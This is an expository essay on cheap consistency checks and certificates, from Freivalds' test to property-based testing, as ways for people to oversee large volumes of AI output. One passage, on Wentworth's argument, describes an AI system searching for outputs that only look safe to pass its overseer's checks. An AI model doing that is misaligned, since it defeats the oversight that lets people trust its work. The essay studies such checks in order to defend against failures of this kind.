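# Cheap checks of global consistency as a way to oversee AI outputs

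## Why outputs that read well piece by piece can still be inconsistent

A global consistency check tests whether the parts of a piece of work, such as a program, proof, plan or report, can all be right together. The check is usually a short program that doesn't judge how good any one part is. Interest in these checks has grown with AI systems that write fluently and at great length, because a careful reader can find every page of a text convincing even when the pages can't all be right.

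Three claims are enough for that. Suppose an incident report contains the claim "p", that the team upgraded a software library; the claim "if p then q", that if the team upgraded the library, it reran the tests; and the claim "not q", that the team did not rerun the tests. Two facts are in play, so there are four possible situations, and each of them makes at least one claim false:

| Team upgraded (p) | Team reran tests (q) | Claims that are false |
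|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | "not q" |
| yes | no | "if p then q" |
| no | no | "p" |
| no | yes | "p" and "not q" |

The three claims cannot all be true, but any two of them can, because for each claim there is a situation in which only that one is false.

A text like this is *locally plausible*, meaning each part looks right to a competent reader who considers it alone. Anyone would notice the inconsistency if the three sentences were side by side, but fewer people would if forty pages separated them. The Penrose tribar, a drawing of an impossible triangle made of three square beams, has the same structure. A carpenter could build any one of its corners, but nobody could build the whole triangle. In *Contextuality*, Abramsky (2020) uses the tribar to introduce exact definitions of local consistency and global inconsistency. They apply to a family of partial descriptions, each covering some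 features of a thing. The family is locally consistent if any two descriptions agree on the features they share. It is globally inconsistent if no single description of all the features agrees with every partial one.

Abramsky studies quantum mechanics, where measurements can be consistent piece by piece but inconsistent as a whole without anyone having made a mistake, because some quantities cannot have definite values at the same time. If a report's claims fit this pattern and all describe one state of affairs, at least one of them is wrong. But claims in a report often describe different states of affairs. For example, "the server is up" on page 3 contradicts "the server is down" on page 9 only if both sentences are about the same time.

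### Invariants and checkers

Suppose an AI system divides a restaurant bill of 120 euros between four people. The shares must add up to 120. This requirement is an *invariant*, a condition that every correct output of a given kind must satisfy. It is also a *global invariant*, because it relates many parts of the output and no part inspected alone can reveal a violation. For example, a share of 34 euros can look fine even when the four shares don't add up to 120. "No share is negative" is an invariant too, but a reader can test it one share at a time. A *checker* is a procedure that tests whether an output satisfies an invariant or a specification. Here it only needs to add the four shares and compare the total with 120.

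If C is the set of correct outputs and I is the set of outputs that satisfy the invariant, then C ⊆ I, so a violation proves an error. But I is usually much larger than C. If the system swaps the amounts of two diners, for example, the total is still 120 and the checker accepts the split. This is a *miss*, a faulty output that a checker accepts.

A *false alarm* is a correct output that a checker rejects. A true invariant produces none if it is programmed correctly, but false alarms occur when the programmed condition is slightly stricter than the one that has to hold. For example, splitting 100 euros equally among three people and rounding to the cent gives shares that add up to 99.99, so a checker that requires exact equality rejects a correct answer. Allowing a difference of two cents would fix this, but it would also let a real one-cent error through.

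*Coverage* is the fraction of possible errors that a set of checks can detect. (Software testers also use the word for the fraction of a program's code that a test runs.) Any coverage figure depends on which errors are counted. For example, checking that the shares of a bill add up to the total detects every error confined to a single share but misses swaps between shares.

An invariant is weaker than a full specification, which determines the answer. Here the specification is that each diner pays for their own dishes plus a quarter of the service charge, so someone with the order slips could recompute every share. The invariant, that the shares add up to the bill, follows from the specification and can be checked without the slips. An invariant also differs from a single test case, which might record that Ana owed 31.40 last Friday. Somebody had to work out that figure beforehand, and it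 applies only to that dinner, whereas the shares must add up to the bill at every dinner, including those where nobody knows the correct shares. A rule of thumb such as "nobody pays more than twice what anyone else pays" might catch more mistakes than checking the sum does, but a correct split can break it if someone orders an expensive dish, so a violation is only a reason to look again.

### What a violation leaves open

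If the four shares add up to 126, either at least one share is wrong or the system misread the total. We can't tell which from the arithmetic. We also can't identify the false claim about the upgraded library by logic alone, because for each of the three claims, the table above includes a coherent situation in which that claim is the false one. Finding the error takes evidence from outside the text, such as a log of which tests ran and when.

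The search can be narrowed, though. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses what it calls minimal unsatisfiable subsets, or *minimal conflicting sets*, which are groups of claims that cannot all be true but could be if any one were removed. Every finite inconsistent collection contains at least one. Adding claims never removes a contradiction, so one can find such a set by discarding claims, keeping the rest inconsistent, until no more can be discarded. At least one claim in that set is false. A long document may contain many such sets, which can overlap and differ in size, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest.

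Overlapping conflicts make repair risky. To restore consistency, an editor or an algorithm like the one He and colleagues propose has to delete at least one claim from every conflict. If one claim clashes separately with two others, the smallest repair is to delete that claim, but it may be true and the other two false. He and colleagues warn against equating consistency with truth. Some inconsistencies reflect honest disagreement between sources, and automatic deletion can then suppress valid minority evidence.

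### A conflict that runs through every claim

A minimal conflicting set can be as large as one likes. The cleanest demonstration in the paper by He and colleagues is a chain of claims about variables z₁, z₂, …, z(N+1), each of which is 0 or 1. There are also N fixed bits x₁, …, x(N), and for each i from 1 to N the chain contains the claim

z(i+1) = z(i) ⊕ x(i).

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 0 when its two inputs are equal and 1 when they differ, so a bit of 1 flips the value and a bit of 0 keeps it. The last claim in the chain is z(N+1) = z₁. For example, a program might have a setting that is on or off by default. Each release note records whether that release reversed the default, and the final line is "the default is now what it was at the start".

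Substituting each claim into the next gives

z(N+1) = z₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x(N),

and this equals z₁ exactly when the bits XOR to zero, in other words when the number of flips is even. With four bits, starting from z₁ = 0:

| x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ | z₁ z₂ z₃ z₄ z₅ | Does z₅ equal z₁? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 | yes |
| **0** 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 | no |
| 1 **1** 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 1 | no |
| 1 0 **0** 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 | no |
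| 1 0 1 **1** | 0 1 1 0 1 | no |

The top row is a consistent set of claims. Each row below it differs by a single bit, shown in bold, and is inconsistent. Starting from z₁ = 1 instead flips every z but doesn't change which rows are consistent.

In the inconsistent rows, all five claims (the four links and the closing one) form one minimal conflicting set, so removing any one of them resolves the conflict. If a link is missing, the value after the gap can be chosen to agree with the closing claim, and if the closing claim is missing, the links alone don't conflict. A reader who has studied all but one of the release notes therefore cannot tell whether the notes are consistent, however carefully they read. A version of the Liar paradox has the same structure. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) describes "Liar cycles", which amount to the equations x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and so on, closed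 by the equation x(n) = not x₁. This is a parity chain with exactly one flip, so any n − 1 of the equations are consistent but all n together are not.

A program can check the chain in one pass while storing a single bit. The task may be much harder for a language model asked to judge all the claims at once. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin found that transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, have difficulty computing parity-like functions robustly. He and colleagues point to this result but add that it sets no strict limit on models used as judges.

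### Comparing pairs and dividing the work

Comparing every claim with every other can miss contradictions, as He and colleagues prove: for any N of at least 3, there is a set of N(N−1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not.

The construction is easiest to understand as a booking problem. Four meetings take place at ten o'clock in a building with three rooms. For each pair of meetings, a schedule includes the claim that the two are in different rooms, which makes six claims. Any two of these claims can be true together, so comparing all fifteen pairs of claims finds no contradiction. But all six together require four rooms, and the building has only three. The general case has N meetings and N − 1 rooms. When N = 3, it reduces to three yes-or-no variables A, B and C, with the claims that A differs from B, B from C, and C from A.

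Even checking every group of five claims would find no inconsistency. If you remove any one of the schedule's six claims, the two meetings that claim kept apart can share a room, and the other five claims can all be true.

The theorem has no bearing on how often conflicts of this size occur in real documents. He and colleagues adapted two fact-checking datasets for their main experiments. In one of them, every planted contradiction is between just two claims, so pairwise comparison could in principle find it. Conflicts among three or four claims, like the one about the upgraded library, seem likely enough in ordinary reports. Long parity chains are probably rare outside code and calculations.

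Reviewers who divide a document between them can miss even a small conflict. When they split an inconsistent set of claims into two parts, either one part is inconsistent by itself or the conflict only appears when the parts are read together. In the second case, both reviewers can check their parts flawlessly and approve them, and the document is still wrong. If someone assigns the claims at random among r reviewers, the chance that one reviewer gets all k claims in a given minimal conflicting set is 1/r^(k−1). For three claims, that is one in four with two reviewers and one in a hundred with ten. The odds are usually better in practice, because people divide documents by chapter and related claims tend to sit in the same chapter, but they are not better for a summary that has to agree with an appendix.

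Reviewers can miss an inconsistency even when their portions overlap. Suppose A, B and C can each take one of two values. One reviewer checks the claim that A differs from B, another that B differs from C, and a third that C differs from A. Each finds that their own claim can be satisfied with either value for each of its variables. Any two reviewers share one variable and agree on which values it could take. This is local consistency in Abramsky's sense, but no assignment of values satisfies all three claims.

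Reviewers can divide the work if they report the right information. In the release-notes example, two people could each take half the notes and report only whether their half contains an odd or an even number of reversals. Those two reports are enough to determine whether the notes are consistent as a whole. Two reports of "I found nothing wrong" are not enough, because each half can look fine when the whole is inconsistent. But the reviewers have to know before they start that they should count reversals, so somebody must already have worked out the global invariant.

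### Why this matters for overseeing AI

Language models produce long, fluent text in which these faults can be far apart. *Lost in Stories* (2026) presents a benchmark for contradictions in long model-written stories and sorts them into five categories and 19 subtypes. Separate answers can also contradict each other. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answers about one case file can all be true at once, and measures this separately from the accuracy of each answer.

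Meanwhile, AI output is growing faster than people can review it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, already see human bottlenecks. Across more than 100,000 developers, AI tools raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In the open-source AI projects they studied,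 human review comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half since early 2024.

The evidence on how many changes get any review is more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human review for 84% of agent-written changes in popular code repositories, although maintainers may look at a change without leaving a record. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which averages by repository so that the largest projects do not dominate, found that the share of agent-written changes with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. But a review that covers only the changed lines can still fail in all the ways described above. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and the written answers stressed how hard it is to validate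 plausible code without reliable knowledge of the surrounding project.

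## When checking an answer costs less than producing it

People who can't review everything an AI system produces need checks that take much less work than redoing the task. Such checks exist for some tasks, and we can even prove how rarely they fail. Blum and Kannan (1995) laid the groundwork in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* by defining what it means to check a program one output at a time.

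### Program checkers

Let f be the function somebody wants to compute, P a program that is supposed to compute it, and x an input. A *program checker* for f is an efficient randomised procedure that receives x and P's output P(x), and may also run P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions for every program P and every input x:

- If P is correct on all inputs, the checker accepts with high probability.
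- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.

The probabilities come from the checker's own random choices, not from assumptions about which bugs are common, so the guarantee holds even if someone wrote the program to deceive its users. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) points out that when P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. A rejection is then a false alarm about P(x), although P does have a bug. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) gives a variant in which the procedure returns either the correct answer or "fail".

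Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism shows why it helps to run P more than once. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose P outputs "not isomorphic" for graphs G and H. The checker secretly picks G or H at random, shuffles its labels, and runs P on G and the shuffled copy. If the original output was right, a correct P will return "isomorphic" exactly when the copy came from G. But if G and H are isomorphic, their shuffled copies look the same, so P's output can match the secret choice only half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer is below one in a million.

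These extra runs take time, and Dumas and Kaltofen (2018) note in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* that checkers of this kind can need more time than the original computation. Checking a matrix product, however, takes much less time than computing it.

### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry of the product AB, you take a row of A and a column of B, multiply the matching entries and add the results. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, each needing n multiplications, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications in total. Faster methods are more complicated. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* introduces the check just after one of them, Strassen's method, because complicated code is more likely to contain bugs.

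Suppose a program returns a matrix C as the product of matrices A and B. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed checking C with a column r of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, where n is the number of columns in C. The checker computes Br, multiplies the result by A to get A(Br), and rejects C if this differs from Cr. A(Br) equals (AB)r, but computing Br first avoids multiplying two matrices.

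For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns (19, 22) and (44, 49) instead. The second row is wrong, but it adds up to 93, the same as the correct row.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 44) | reject |
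| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 49) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | accept |

Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error, so it survives one round with probability 1/2.

Any wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, so that the two sides of the comparison differ by Dr. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d·r(j) + s, where s is the contribution of the other columns and depends only on the other bits of r. For any fixed choice of those bits, entry i is s if r(j) = 0 and s + d if r(j) = 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. Since r(j) is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the test detects the error with probability at least 1/2. A correct C always passes if the arithmetic is exact, but with rounded decimals the comparison needs a small tolerance.

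For n = 1,000, one round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3 million multiplications. Computing the full product takes a billion by the schoolbook method and roughly 280 million by Strassen's faster method. Twenty independent rounds take 60 million, or 6% of the schoolbook count, and a wrong C has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of passing them all, which is less than one in a million.

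When C is correct, A(Br) = Cr holds for every r, so each choice of r gives a global invariant. A wrong C can satisfy many of these invariants, but never more than half. So r has to be random, and nobody should know it before the program has committed to C. If the program's author knew that r would be (1, 1), the wrong matrix in the example would pass every time. When the two sides can't exchange messages, the checker can't choose r after seeing the answer. For this case, Dumas and Kaltofen derive the random choices from a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the input and the claimed result. Changing the result then changes the test, although the method's security rests on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

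"Casting out nines", an older check that uses no randomness, tests a multiplication by replacing each number with its digit sum, repeatedly, until one digit is left. McConnell and colleagues trace it back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. In 37 × 48 = 1,776, the three numbers reduce to 1, 3 and 3, and the answer passes because 1 × 3 = 3. But 1,767, with two digits swapped, also reduces to 3 and passes. The method compares remainders after division by 9, so it misses every error that is a multiple of 9. Comparing remainders after division by 7 would catch this one, and using a prime chosen at random from a large enough range catches any given error with high probability.

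### Certificates

Freivalds' test needs only the inputs and the answer. For many other tasks, a fast check also needs extra data from the program that produced the answer. A *certifying algorithm* returns this data, called a *certificate*, with each answer.

Suppose a program has to decide whether the points of a graph can be coloured red and blue so that every edge joins a red point to a blue one. If the answer is yes, the colouring is the certificate, and a checker only has to check each edge. If the answer is no, the certificate is a cycle with an odd number of edges. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a cycle of five points, a to e. If a is red, then b must be blue, c red, d blue and e red. But e is joined to a, so a would have to be blue.

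Each edge represents the claim "these two points have different colours", and the edges of an odd cycle form a minimal conflicting set. The graph may have a million edges, each satisfiable on its own, but the certificate consists of five that cannot all be satisfied together. The checker confirms that those five edges are in the graph and form a cycle of odd length.

Finding the cycle takes little extra work. The program colours one point red, gives its neighbours the opposite colour, and continues outwards, recording where each point got its colour. If it finds an edge whose ends have the same colour, it traces both ends back until the two paths meet. The paths and the edge together form an odd cycle. The user doesn't need to know that every graph without a valid colouring contains such a cycle, which takes some mathematics to prove. They only need to understand why an odd cycle rules out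 a colouring.

The approach grew out of a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and Näher maintained. LEDA included a test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that had failed this test, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They needed days to find the bug, and decided that programs should justify their answers in a form users can easily check. According to McConnell and colleagues, the module for this test has about 900 lines of code and its checkers have 130. Another module, which finds the largest set of edges in a graph that share no endpoints, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

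A checker this small is enough because its verdict depends only on the input, the answer and the certificate, not on how the program found the last two. The *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be right for the check to be valid, is the checker and the mathematical fact behind it. It wouldn't grow if a neural network with a trillion parameters replaced the 900 lines. But the user learns only that this answer is correct, and nothing about the next one.

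Small checkers can still be wrong. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) set out to prove LEDA's checkers correct and found that the one for pairings never tested whether the pairs were edges of the graph. In a dating service, it could have approved couples who weren't on each other's lists.

A checker can also be larger than the program whose output it checks. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) describes one for Scratch, a programming language used mostly by children. An untrusted optimiser of 3,060 lines proposes simplifications to a project, and a trusted checker of 9,921 lines independently checks whether each one leaves the project's visible behaviour unchanged, rejecting any it can't verify. It accepted at least one simplification in 283 of 300 real projects, mostly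 tidying such as deleting unused images. But after the checker had passed all the tests written for its individual parts, an audit found that it still accepted eight kinds of harmful change. In one of them, the optimiser deleted an unused costume from a character, which shifted the numbering of the other costumes and so changed the costume number that another character displayed. Si and Zhang fixed all eight, and the repaired checker then rejected all 4,278 deliberately corrupted simplifications in a further trial.

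Certificates also vary in how much extra computation they take to produce. The extra work is negligible for two-colouring, but it multiplies the running time of LEDA's drawing test by between 2 and 10. For deciding whether a graph stays connected after losing any two points, the best certifying method known to McConnell and colleagues in 2010 took time proportional to the square of the number of points, while methods without certificates took time proportional to the size of the graph.

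In theory, certificates are nearly always available. McConnell and colleagues prove that if there is a formal proof that a program answers correctly on every input, that proof and a record of the run can serve as the certificate. A proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs, could check it. But the difficulty is then finding the proof, and McConnell and colleagues recommend certificates specifically for programs where a full proof is infeasible.

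They also describe a task that a program can do but not certify. The input is a program and its data, with a promise that the program will eventually stop. The task is to return the program's result, which is easy to do by running it. A certifying version would have to stop on every input, including those that break the promise, and return either a result or a proof that the promise is false. No algorithm can do this, for the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

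### Whether checking is easier in general

The same impossibility is at the centre of a dispute about overseeing AI. Everyday experience suggests that checking is easier than producing. Reviewing a paper takes less time than writing one, and testing a password is easier than guessing it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that such examples are a biased sample. The argument has three steps:

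1. The standard examples from computer science belong to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some of these problems no quick method finds a solution.
2. A problem only counts as being in NP if its solutions are easy to check. So P ≠ NP supports a modest claim, that checking is easier than solving for some of the problems where checking is easy. It has no bearing on other problems.
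3. For other problems the order can reverse. Writing a program that halts (eventually stops) is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

The impossibility in the last step goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a program H could always decide whether a program halts on a given input. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt, so H cannot exist.

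Turing's theorem is settled mathematics, but its relevance to oversight is disputed. The theorem rules out a checker that can tell whether any program halts with no misses and no false alarms. An overseer doesn't need a checker that works for every program. It only needs to recognise some programs that halt, and can send back the rest with a request for another. For example, a checker could accept only programs without loops or recursion (functions that call themselves). It would have no misses, because such programs always halt. It would have many false alarms, but each would only require another attempt.

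The overseer can also ask for a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easier to check. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors generally requires factoring it, which is far more work. If the two primes come with the product, the check is easy. Similarly, an AI system could deliver a program with an argument for why it halts, and the overseer could reject any argument that is too hard to follow.

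Wentworth responds that the difficulty returns when the producer is working against the checker. A system that searches for outputs the overseer will accept may find one that only looks safe, and then nobody will reject it. In secure software, for example, an attacker needs only one hole, so the reviewer has to rule out all of them. Defenders of checking reply that a hole is easy to confirm once someone points it out, if necessary by carrying out the attack, so other AI systems could do the searching. Proposals for debate between AI systems build on this idea. But confirming each reported flaw doesn't show that none are left, and Wentworth adds that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where checking fails. Both the defenders' point and Wentworth's seem right, and how much confidence to place in a search that finds no flaws depends on how thorough it was.

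Even without an adversary, if a checker misses any faulty outputs, sending correct ones back raises the share of accepted outputs that are faulty. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct and 100 are faulty, and that the checker misses one of the faulty ones. If it accepts all 900 correct outputs, one accepted output in 901 is faulty. If it accepts only 90 of them because the rest are too hard to check, one in 91 is. In the second case, the overseer also needs ten times as many attempts per usable answer.

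The larger loss comes when nobody can check the best outputs. The overseer then gets only the best checkable output, and loses the difference in value between the two. For the Scratch optimiser the loss is small, because a project without the rejected simplification still works as before. It would be much larger if the best medical treatment worked for reasons no expert could follow, and the only treatments with understandable justifications were mediocre. If no adequate output is checkable, rejecting everything is safe but leaves the task undone. The reply to Wentworth therefore holds for tasks where good checkable answers exist. The halting example doesn't show how many important tasks are like that, which is an empirical question.

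### A limit on certifying whole systems

So far the checks have concerned single outputs. One might hope to avoid them by certifying the AI system itself, once and for all. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, considers procedures that certify a system as aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the objectives people intended, and argues that no such procedure can have all three of these properties:

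- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system, so it has no misses.
- *Generality*: it certifies every aligned system, so it has no false alarms, and the certificate covers every possible input.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal gives a procedure for each pair of properties. For simple neural networks and simple specifications, one can examine every region of inputs on which the network behaves like a single linear formula. This is sound and general, but the number of regions can grow exponentially. Testing a network of fixed size on a limited range of inputs can be sound and tractable, but the certificate doesn't cover other inputs. Using a model trained on human preferences to score systems is tractable and general, but it can give a misaligned system a high score.

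The full theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Alignment depends only on what a system computes, and some systems have it while others lack it.
- Two systems that compute exactly the same thing can still differ in alignment.
- The certificate has to cover an unlimited range of inputs.
- The procedure can examine the system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs.

The first two assumptions contradict each other. If alignment depends only on what a system computes, two systems that compute the same thing can't differ in alignment. Agarwal's evidence for the second assumption mostly concerns systems that behave alike in training but differently afterwards, and these systems don't compute the same thing.

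The conclusion still holds, though, because one part of the proof establishes it without the second assumption. A procedure that is both sound and general would have to decide correctly, for every system, whether a property holds on all inputs. For simple networks this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no fast procedure exists if P ≠ NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, no procedure exists even with unlimited time. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The second group includes some idealised versions of today's language models, with unlimited precision or unlimited room for written reasoning. Real models have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle, but trying every case would take far too long.

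This limit applies only to procedures that must be right about every system. A developer could still design a particular system to be easy to certify, just as a programmer can avoid loops. Agarwal notes that certification becomes possible again if one accepts some false alarms, which is the same concession as sending back whatever one can't check. The result also doesn't apply to checks on single answers. Freivalds' test shows that a matrix is almost certainly the right product, whether or not the program that produced it is aligned. But when an AI system's output is a program, its users need it to work on inputs that nobody has tried yet, so the check must again cover every input.

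## Properties that code must satisfy on every input

In *property-based testing*, a programmer writes a condition that a program's output must satisfy for every input. Nobody can run the program on every input, so a computer tests the condition on hundreds of random ones. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced this method for the programming language Haskell, and many other languages now have a library for it, such as Hypothesis for Python.

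Testers call the condition a *property*. It is an invariant that relates a program's output to its input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the full claim as

for every x, pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)),

where f is the program, pre(x) means that x is an input the program accepts, and P is the property. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test samples them. It needs a *generator*, which draws random inputs, and a checker, which evaluates P on each input and its output. (Software testers call this checker an *oracle*.)

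### A bill split three ways

Suppose an AI system writes a function that charges a restaurant bill to several cards. The function divides the total by the number of diners and rounds to the nearest cent. For a bill of 100.00 and three diners, it returns three shares of 33.33. Each share looks right, but they add up to 99.99, which leaves the restaurant a cent short. The same rounding would be fine for telling diners roughly what they owe.

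An ordinary test, which covers a single chosen input, can easily miss this. For example, 120.00 between four diners gives 30.00 each, which is correct. A property-based test takes four steps:

1. *State a property.* For any total in whole cents and any number of diners, the shares add up to the total.
2. *Generate inputs.* The library draws, say, totals up to 10,000.00 and between 1 and 20 diners.
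3. *Look for a violation.* The function passes only if the total in cents is a multiple of the number of diners, which is true for about 18% of these inputs. Five random inputs in a row would all pass only about once in 5,000 attempts.
4. *Shrink it.* Suppose the first violation is 7,413.58 between 17 diners, where the shares come out five cents short. The library tries smaller totals and fewer diners, keeping each change that still gives a violation, until it can't simplify any further. It ends with one cent between two diners.

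In the small example, each diner owes half a cent, and rounding charges either both of them a cent or neither, so the total is wrong. A better function rounds every share down and then adds the leftover cents to the shares one at a time. It splits 100 three ways as 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33.

This version passes, but so does a function that charges the first diner 100.00 and the others nothing. A second property, that no two shares differ by more than a cent, rules out that function. A function that returns a single share of 100.00 still satisfies both properties, so the test also needs a third, that there is one share per diner. Together the three properties determine the amounts, leaving open only who pays the extra cent.

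It's easy to check too few properties. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order, which a function that loses elements can pass. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a function. It sorts by splitting the list around its first number and drops any other number equal to it, so 2, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2. The test also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

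Passing a property-based test is weaker evidence than passing Freivalds' test for matrix products, which catches every wrong answer with probability at least 1/2 per round. Property-based testing has no minimum probability of catching a bug. If a bug affects a fraction ε of the inputs that the generator draws, the chance that N inputs all miss it is (1 − ε)^N. With 100 inputs, Hypothesis's default, the chance of missing a bug is 37% if it affects one input in a hundred and 99% if it affects one in ten thousand.

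Many bugs show up on enough inputs to be found quickly, though. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted small faults in 40 projects. Of the faults that property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs, and the average property-based test found about 50 times as many faults as the average ordinary test. Ordinary tests still caught many faults that property-based tests missed. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, reports that of the 1,610 faults detected in the same study, ordinary tests caught 1,365 and property-based tests caught 467, presumably because the projects had far more ordinary tests. Only property-based tests caught the 245 faults that ordinary tests missed.

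### Where to find properties

*Round-trip* properties are often the easiest to write. Encoding data and then decoding it should return the original, so decode(encode(x)) = x. The tester doesn't need to know what the encoded form should look like, but because the test never checks that form, it misses errors that cancel out. If a program swaps the day and month when it saves a date and swaps them back when it loads it, the test passes, but any other program that opens the file reads the wrong date.

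*Conserved totals*, as in the bill, apply wherever a program divides, moves or regroups something. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports a violation in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service. One function splits a table of entries into chunks, which should give the original table when put back together, but it returned the first chunk repeatedly. Each chunk was a piece of the table, so nobody could have found the bug by examining one chunk.

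Properties about *order* apply to sorting, ranking and scheduling. A related property is *idempotence*: applying a function twice gives the same result as applying it once, or f(f(x)) = f(x). Removing duplicates from a list and tidying the spacing of a text should both be idempotent. A function that returns its input unchanged is also idempotent, so this property must be checked alongside others.

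*Agreement between two implementations* is a useful check when someone has already solved the same problem. In *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026), AI agents tested Rust rewrites of the standard Unix tools, the bash shell and the version-control program git against the originals. In about eight hours, with a budget of $100 per program, they found 30, 17 and 14 bugs respectively. The two implementations can also be parts of one program. An agent studied by Naziri and colleagues tested the compiler Clang by doing the same calculation once while a program was being compiled and once while it was running, and got two different results. A disagreement doesn't show which implementation is wrong, and two implementations can agree because both contain the same mistake.

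A *metamorphic relation* states how a program's outputs on related inputs must compare, so it can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right output for any input. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x) for every x. Similarly, a database query for rows with "price below 50 and in stock" must not return more rows than a query for "price below 50". If it does, at least one of the two results is wrong.

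The filter relation is weak because a database that loses the same ten rows both times still passes. A tighter relation uses three queries, which select the rows where the price is below 50, not below 50, or missing. Every row matches exactly one query, so the results must add up to the whole table. If only the first query loses ten rows, the total is ten short. SQLancer, a tool for testing databases, uses a relation of this kind. Metamorphic relations also work for software that runs language models, where a prompt has no single correct response. Naziri and colleagues describe tests of whether the response stays the same when the server handles other requests at the same time.

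### AI systems that write the properties

Programmers use property-based testing less than ordinary testing, and Maaz and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding good properties. Language models did not help much at first. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), models wrote tests from the documentation of Python libraries. According to Maaz and colleagues, only 41% of the tests from the best setup ran without error and passed on the existing code, and they captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

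Maaz and colleagues instead built an agent that can read a whole Python module, propose properties, write and run the tests, and judge whether each failure is a real bug. Its instructions allow only properties explicitly stated in the code. On 100 popular packages, using Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% of them valid. The model also scored all the reports, and of the 21 with full marks, 18 (86%) were valid. One of these bugs was in NumPy, a numerical library with more than 500 million downloads a month, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did.

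The 56% may be too high for the reports as a whole, because the researchers drew their sample after excluding the fifth that the model scored lowest. It was also hard to judge what counts as a bug. The two reviewers' agreement before they discussed their differences was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some of the false alarms came from properties that were reasonable but nobody had promised. Easter falls on a Sunday, so the agent reported a function that returned other days of the week for some years. The maintainers replied that the function deliberately used a different calendar, though they agreed that this was confusing. In another case, the agent expected a class named LookupDict, built on Python's dictionary type, to behave like a dictionary. The maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to. More testing would not settle such cases, because they depend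 on what the code was intended to do.

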